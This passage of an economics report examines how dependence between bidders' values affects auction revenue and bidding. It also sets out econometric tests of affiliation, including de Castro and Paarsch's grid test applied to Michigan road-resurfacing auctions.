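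Milgrom and Weber suggest that their ranking may explain why most auctions, an estimated 75% or more, are ascending. De Castro answers that revenue equivalence could explain it too. Open auctions were the practical choice when few bidders could write, and if all formats earn the same revenue, sellers never had a reason to switch.

### More dependence with two bidders

When bidders know their own values, bidding that value is a weakly dominant strategy in a second-price auction, whatever the joint distribution. A change in dependence then leaves the bids alone and affects only how often high values coincide. With two bidders, revenue is the expected minimum of the two values. For values 0, 1, 2 and so on,

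E[min(X₁, X₂)] = Σₛ P(X₁ ≥ s, X₂ ≥ s),

where s runs over 1, 2 and so on. Each term is the probability that both values are high, so a move up the concordance order never lowers revenue. Equivalently, the minimum is a supermodular function. In the shared-signal example, revenue is 5/9 + 4k/9, which rises from 0.60 at k = 0.1 to 0.73 at k = 0.4.

Basak and colleagues prove that revenue in this auction rises when the two values become more similar in the CAD order, which requires each type to think it likelier that the other bidder has exactly the same value. For two variables CAD implies the concordance order, so their result is a special case. The concordance order also covers distributions that CAD leaves unranked, such as normal values. If both values have mean μ and standard deviation σ, revenue is

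μ − σ·√((1 − ρ)/π),

which rises with the correlation ρ. The bank-run distributions from the previous section, read as values, show that a higher rank need not mean strictly higher revenue. Their two transformations replace the pairs (0,2) and (1,1) with (0,1) and (1,2). The minima add up to 1 before and after, so revenue is unchanged.

The extra revenue comes at the bidders' expense. The minimum and maximum sum to X₁ + X₂, whose mean depends only on the marginals. If dependence raises the expected minimum by some amount, it lowers the winner's expected value by the same amount, so the winner's expected profit falls by twice as much. In the shared-signal example, raising k from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts that profit from 0.80 to 0.53.

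### Three or more bidders

The result no longer holds with three bidders. Suppose each value is 0 or 1. The second-price auction then earns 1 if at least two bidders have value 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Probability of value 1 | Revenue, independent values | Revenue, all values equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.2 |

When value 1 is common, independent values make it very likely that at least two bidders have it, while equal values leave a 20% chance that none does. When value 1 is rare, two independent bidders seldom share it, so equal values earn more. Independence earns more exactly when the probability of value 1 is above 1/2. Perfectly equal values rank above independent ones in every dependence order used in this report, so no such order is enough to predict whether dependence raises or lowers revenue.

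The second-highest of three values is not supermodular, because it treats two bidders' values as complements or substitutes depending on the third. If the third bidder has value 0, revenue is the minimum of the other two values. If the third has value 1, revenue is their maximum, so one more value of 1 is enough and a second adds nothing. More generally, the second-highest of three values equals

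min(x₁, x₂) + min(x₁, x₃) + min(x₂, x₃) − 2·min(x₁, x₂, x₃).

A move up the supermodular order raises the mean of every minimum in this expression, and the last one enters with a minus sign.

The table shows the revenue when the shared-signal example has more bidders.

| Bidders | k = 0 | k = 0.4 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1 |

With three bidders, the price is the median value. The distribution is symmetric around 1, so the expected price is 1 at every k. With four bidders, the price is the second-highest of four values, which tends to be high when the values are independent, and dependence lowers the seller's expected revenue.

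### Bids that fall when bidders join

In *The Affiliation Effect in First-Price Auctions* (2005), Joris Pinkse and Guofu Tan showed that dependence can also reverse the usual effect of competition in a first-price auction, so that bidders with affiliated private values bid less when they face more rivals. More rivals make it riskier to bid low, but winning against more rivals is stronger evidence that the rivals' values are low. Pinkse and Tan call the second influence the affiliation effect.

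For example, suppose a market is hot or cold with equal probability. In a hot market, each bidder's value is uniform between 1 and 2. In a cold market, it is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability 0.9 and between 1 and 2 with probability 0.1. The values are affiliated. The equilibrium bids of a bidder with value 1.2 are as follows.

| | One rival | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hot market before bidding | 0.91 | 0.91 |
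| Probability of a hot market after winning | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Bid | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A win over two rivals suggests that the market is cold and their values are probably below 1, so this bidder can bid less. At higher values the usual effect of competition dominates again, and a bidder with value 1.5 bids 1.14 against one rival and 1.17 against two.

In common-value auctions, the winner's curse is also known to make bids fall as bidders join, because winning means that every rival had a lower estimate of the object's worth. Given Pinkse and Tan's result, falling bids alone cannot show that an auction has common values.

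## Testing affiliation on bidding data

Whether values in a particular market are affiliated is an empirical question, but an econometrician observes bids, not values. If each bidder's equilibrium bid strictly increases with their value, the bids are affiliated exactly when the values are, because strictly increasing transformations and their inverses preserve affiliation. A test on bids therefore jointly tests affiliation of values and monotone bidding, so a rejection may mean that either assumption fails.

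### What bids can identify

In a first-price auction with private values, the first-order condition lets an econometrician work back from a bid b to the value v behind it:

v = b + G(b|b)/g(b|b).

Here G(b|b) is the probability that the highest rival bid is at most b, given that the bidder's own bid is b, and g(b|b) is the corresponding density. Both can be estimated when the data include every bid. *Structural Estimation of the Affiliated Private Value Auction Model* (Li, Perrigne and Vuong, 2002) proves that the bids identify the joint distribution of affiliated private values without assuming a functional form for it. Data from an English auction are less informative because they don't show the most the winner would have paid.

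Bids do not reveal whether values are private. Laffont and Vuong (1996), in *Structural Analysis of Auction Data*, showed that any model with affiliated values, including common values, produces the same bids as some model with affiliated private values. When a bidder's value depends on rivals' signals, the left side of the equation above becomes v(x, x), the object's expected value when the bidder and the strongest rival both have signal x. A bidder with private value v(x, x) would bid the same amount.

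For example, suppose two bidders have independent signals, uniform between 0 and 1. In one model, each bidder's value is their own signal. In the other, both bidders value the object at the average of the two signals. In both models, v(x, x) = x and a bidder with signal x bids x/2. But a winner with signal x expects a profit of x/2 in the first model and x/4 in the second, because winning means the rival's signal was lower.

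This result does not undermine a test of affiliation, since bids rise with signals in both models. But it means that the test concerns the signals, and that we cannot check the assumption of private values with the same data.

### The grid test

De Castro and Paarsch (2010), in *Testing affiliation in private-values models of first-price auctions using grid distributions*, base their test on the fact that dividing an affiliated density into cells leaves the cell probabilities affiliated. With N bidders per auction, the test works as follows:

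1. Rescale the bids to lie between 0 and 1, and cut this range into k intervals. This gives kᴺ cells.
2. Count the auctions that fall in each cell.
3. Find the cell probabilities p that maximise the log-likelihood Σ y·ln p, where y is the count in each cell, subject to symmetry between the bidders.
4. Maximise again, adding the affiliation inequalities between products of cell probabilities. In logarithms, each inequality is linear: ln p(x∨y) + ln p(x∧y) − ln p(x) − ln p(y) ≥ 0.
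5. Take twice the difference between the two maxima as the test statistic.

If no cell is empty, only blocks of neighbouring cells need checking. With two symmetric bidders and three intervals, this leaves three inequalities:

p₀₀p₁₁ ≥ p₀₁², p₁₁p₂₂ ≥ p₁₂², p₀₁p₁₂ ≥ p₁₁p₀₂.

With three symmetric bidders, nine are enough. The intervals may have different widths, because the widths cancel from every inequality.

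If an inequality holds strictly in the true distribution, a large enough sample will satisfy it too, and it adds nothing to the statistic. If it holds with equality, as every inequality does under independence, the sample violates it about half the time because of sampling error. The statistic therefore follows a weighted average of chi-squared distributions instead of the usual single one. The weights depend on the unknown true probabilities, so de Castro and Paarsch use bounds on the critical value that David Kodde and Franz Palm published in 1986. The test rejects affiliation if the statistic is above the upper bound, does not reject it if the statistic is below the lower bound, and is inconclusive in between. For a test of inequalities alone at the 5% level, the lower bound is 2.71.

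### Road contracts in Michigan

De Castro and Paarsch apply the test to auctions in which firms bid to resurface roads for Michigan's Department of Transportation and the lowest bid wins. They use the 278 auctions with exactly three bidders, which gives 834 bids. The bids range from about $42,000 to $5.7 million per mile, mostly because the jobs differ. To remove these differences, they regress the logarithm of each bid on the logarithm of the state engineer's cost estimate, which explains about 97% of the variation, and test the residuals.

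The table shows the maximised log-likelihoods for two grids. The first cuts the range in half, and the second cuts it at 0.4 and 0.6.

| Restriction | Two intervals (8 cells) | Three intervals (27 cells) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −442.50 | not reported |
| Symmetry | −444.88 | −715.72 |
| Symmetry and affiliation | −444.88 | −716.49 |
| Symmetry and independence | not reported | −784.67 |

The first test, on a two-interval grid, provides no evidence against affiliation. Its statistic, 4.76, compares symmetric affiliation with no restriction, and all of it comes from imposing symmetry, since adding affiliation does not lower the likelihood. De Castro and Paarsch call this test inconclusive because 4.76 lies between the bounds. On the three-interval grid, the statistic for affiliation is 1.54, which is below the lower bound, so the test does not reject affiliation. Replacing affiliation with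 independence gives a statistic of 137.9, so the bids are clearly dependent.

The test results call for caution, partly because firms may know things about a job that the engineer's estimate does not capture, such as a difficult site. De Castro and Paarsch acknowledge that such shared knowledge could make the residuals look strongly dependent even if costs are nearly independent once the job is known. The data are also sparse at the top of the grid, with only 9.6% of bids in the highest interval. If bids were independent, we would expect only about 0.25 of the 278 auctions to have all three bids there.

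If costs are affiliated, Milgrom and Weber's ranking implies that a second-price or English format would cost Michigan less. De Castro and Paarsch find it puzzling that the state uses sealed bids and suggest that sealed bidding may make collusion harder.

### A violation that comes from sampling noise

Suppose two bidders each submit a bid that falls into one of three intervals, and the true distribution is affiliated. The table shows the number of auctions in each cell for one possible sample of 100, with the expected number in brackets.

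| | Bid 2 low | Bid 2 middle | Bid 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid 1 low | 17 (18) | 8 (10) | 9 (5) |
| Bid 1 middle | 12 (10) | 15 (14) | 9 (10) |
| Bid 1 high | 4 (5) | 11 (10) | 15 (18) |

The expected numbers satisfy every affiliation inequality. In the sample, the four cells in the top right violate theirs, because 8·9 = 72 is less than 9·15 = 135. This is mainly because the low-high cell has four more auctions than expected. In roughly half of all samples of 100 auctions from this distribution, at least one of the four blocks of neighbouring cells violates its inequality, so rejecting affiliation whenever an inequality fails would be a bad rule.

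The likelihood comparison accounts for the noise. The best affiliated fit changes only the four cells in the failing block, from 8, 9, 15 and 9 to about 9.5, 7.5, 13.5 and 10.5. The statistic is 0.96, well below the critical value of 2.71.

### A violation that merged cells hide

Coarse grids have the opposite problem. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction draw their values from the shared-signal example at k = 0.4. Each bids their value, so the bids have the same joint distribution as the values, which are not affiliated, as shown earlier. Merging the values 1 and 2 gives this table.

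| | Bid 2 is 0 | Bid 2 is 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid 1 is 0 | 6/30 | 4/30 |
| Bid 1 is 1 or 2 | 4/30 | 16/30 |

The only inequality left is 96/900 ≥ 16/900, which holds. Merging 0 and 1 instead gives the same numbers in a different order. Because two binary variables are affiliated whenever their covariance is nonnegative, a test on a two-by-two grid can detect only negative dependence. It misses the failure of affiliation at every k between 0 and 1, however many auctions the sample contains.

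A test on a three-by-three grid can detect the failure, but it may need a large sample. A symmetric test with critical value 2.71 needs about 140 auctions to reject with probability 0.8 at k = 0.4, and about 1,700 at k = 0.1, according to a standard large-sample approximation.

Finer grids leave few auctions in each cell. With three bidders and four intervals, the grid has 64 cells, which would leave the Michigan sample with about four auctions per cell. De Castro and Paarsch prove that their test eventually detects any failure of affiliation as the sample grows. The proof assumes that the true density is constant on the cells of some grid, and that the test's grid becomes fine enough as the sample grows. They argue that the first assumption is mild because grid distributions can approximate any distribution arbitrarily closely. But it does not guarantee that the grid chosen for a sample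 of fixed size is fine enough.

In the working-paper version, de Castro and Paarsch (2009) also simulate the test with three bidders, three intervals, and samples of 100 and 250 auctions. The simulated bids are independent, weakly affiliated, or negatively correlated, with correlations of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The test detects the negatively correlated bids well. The simulations do not include bids that are positively dependent but not affiliated, which are harder to detect and matter more for choosing between affiliation and a weaker condition.

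### Tests that do not rely on a single grid

*A consistent nonparametric test of affiliation in auction models* (Jun, Pinkse and Wan, 2010) avoids the assumption about grids. Its test detects every departure from affiliation as the sample grows, and the test statistic has a standard normal distribution in large samples when bids are independent, the borderline case. The researcher must still choose a tuning parameter that depends on the sample size. De Castro and Paarsch object that a rejection leaves the researcher without guidance on what to do next. With a grid, the researcher can apply de Castro's exact equilibrium test to the estimated distribution and calculate the revenue of each auction format.

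*Lattice-Based Characterizations and Inference for Multivariate Dependence* proposes choosing a finite list of inequalities and estimating both sides of each from sample frequencies. In large samples, the estimated gaps are jointly normal, so all the inequalities can be tested at once while controlling the probability of a false rejection. The method needs no density estimate and works even when bidders submit identical bids with positive probability.

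The condition it tests is implied by affiliation, and compares events of two kinds: one group of variables lies in chosen sets, and the other variables lie below chosen thresholds. For two bidders in the shared-signal example at k = 0.4, one such inequality is

P(X₁ = 2, X₂ = 0)·P(X₁ = 1, X₂ ≤ 1) ≤ P(X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0)·P(X₁ = 2, X₂ ≤ 1).

The left side is 16/900 and the right side is 8/900, so the inequality fails, as it does for every k strictly between 0 and 1. A test that includes this comparison can therefore detect the failure in a large enough sample, but a test that omits it may not. So while a rejection is evidence against affiliation, a failure to reject does not establish it.

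Affiliation can also be tested using firms' decisions to bid. Tong Li and Bingyu Zhang did this for Oregon timber auctions, using a parametric model in which the firms' signals may be affiliated. According to de Castro and Paarsch, they found only a small degree of affiliation, possibly because a yes-or-no decision reveals less than a bid. Because entry is binary, data on a pair of firms can show only whether their entry decisions are positively correlated. Any further conclusion about affiliation has to come from the parametric model.

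### Estimating under affiliation

Other researchers assume affiliation and estimate its strength. Li, Perrigne and Vuong's method does not impose affiliation, so the values it recovers need not be consistent with an equilibrium. It also becomes imprecise as the number of bidders grows, because it estimates a joint density with one dimension per bidder.

*Semiparametric Estimation in Models of First-Price, Sealed-Bid Auctions with Affiliation* (Hubbard, Li and Paarsch, 2011) solves both problems with a copula, the joint distribution of the variables' ranks. When bids are an increasing function of values, the two have the same ranks and therefore the same copula. The method first estimates the marginal distribution of bids without assuming a functional form. It then fits a one-parameter copula from the Clayton, Frank or Gumbel family to the ranks, restricting the parameter to the range where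 the copula is affiliated. Finally, it uses both estimates to recover the value behind each bid.

As the sample grows, the error in the estimated joint density of values can then shrink at the same rate as the error in the estimated density of a single value. Hubbard and colleagues check the method on simulated procurement auctions with three bidders and independent costs. With 200 auctions, the mean squared error of the recovered costs is between 0.00055 and 0.00065 for the three copulas. It is 0.006 for Li, Perrigne and Vuong's estimator, even when it uses the logarithms of the bids, as they recommend for skewed data.

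Hubbard and colleagues reject independence for the Michigan road auctions and find strong affiliation. But their method does not test affiliation, because every distribution it can choose is affiliated. Bids that are positively dependent but not affiliated, as in the shared-signal example, could also lead to a rejection of independence and a positive parameter estimate.
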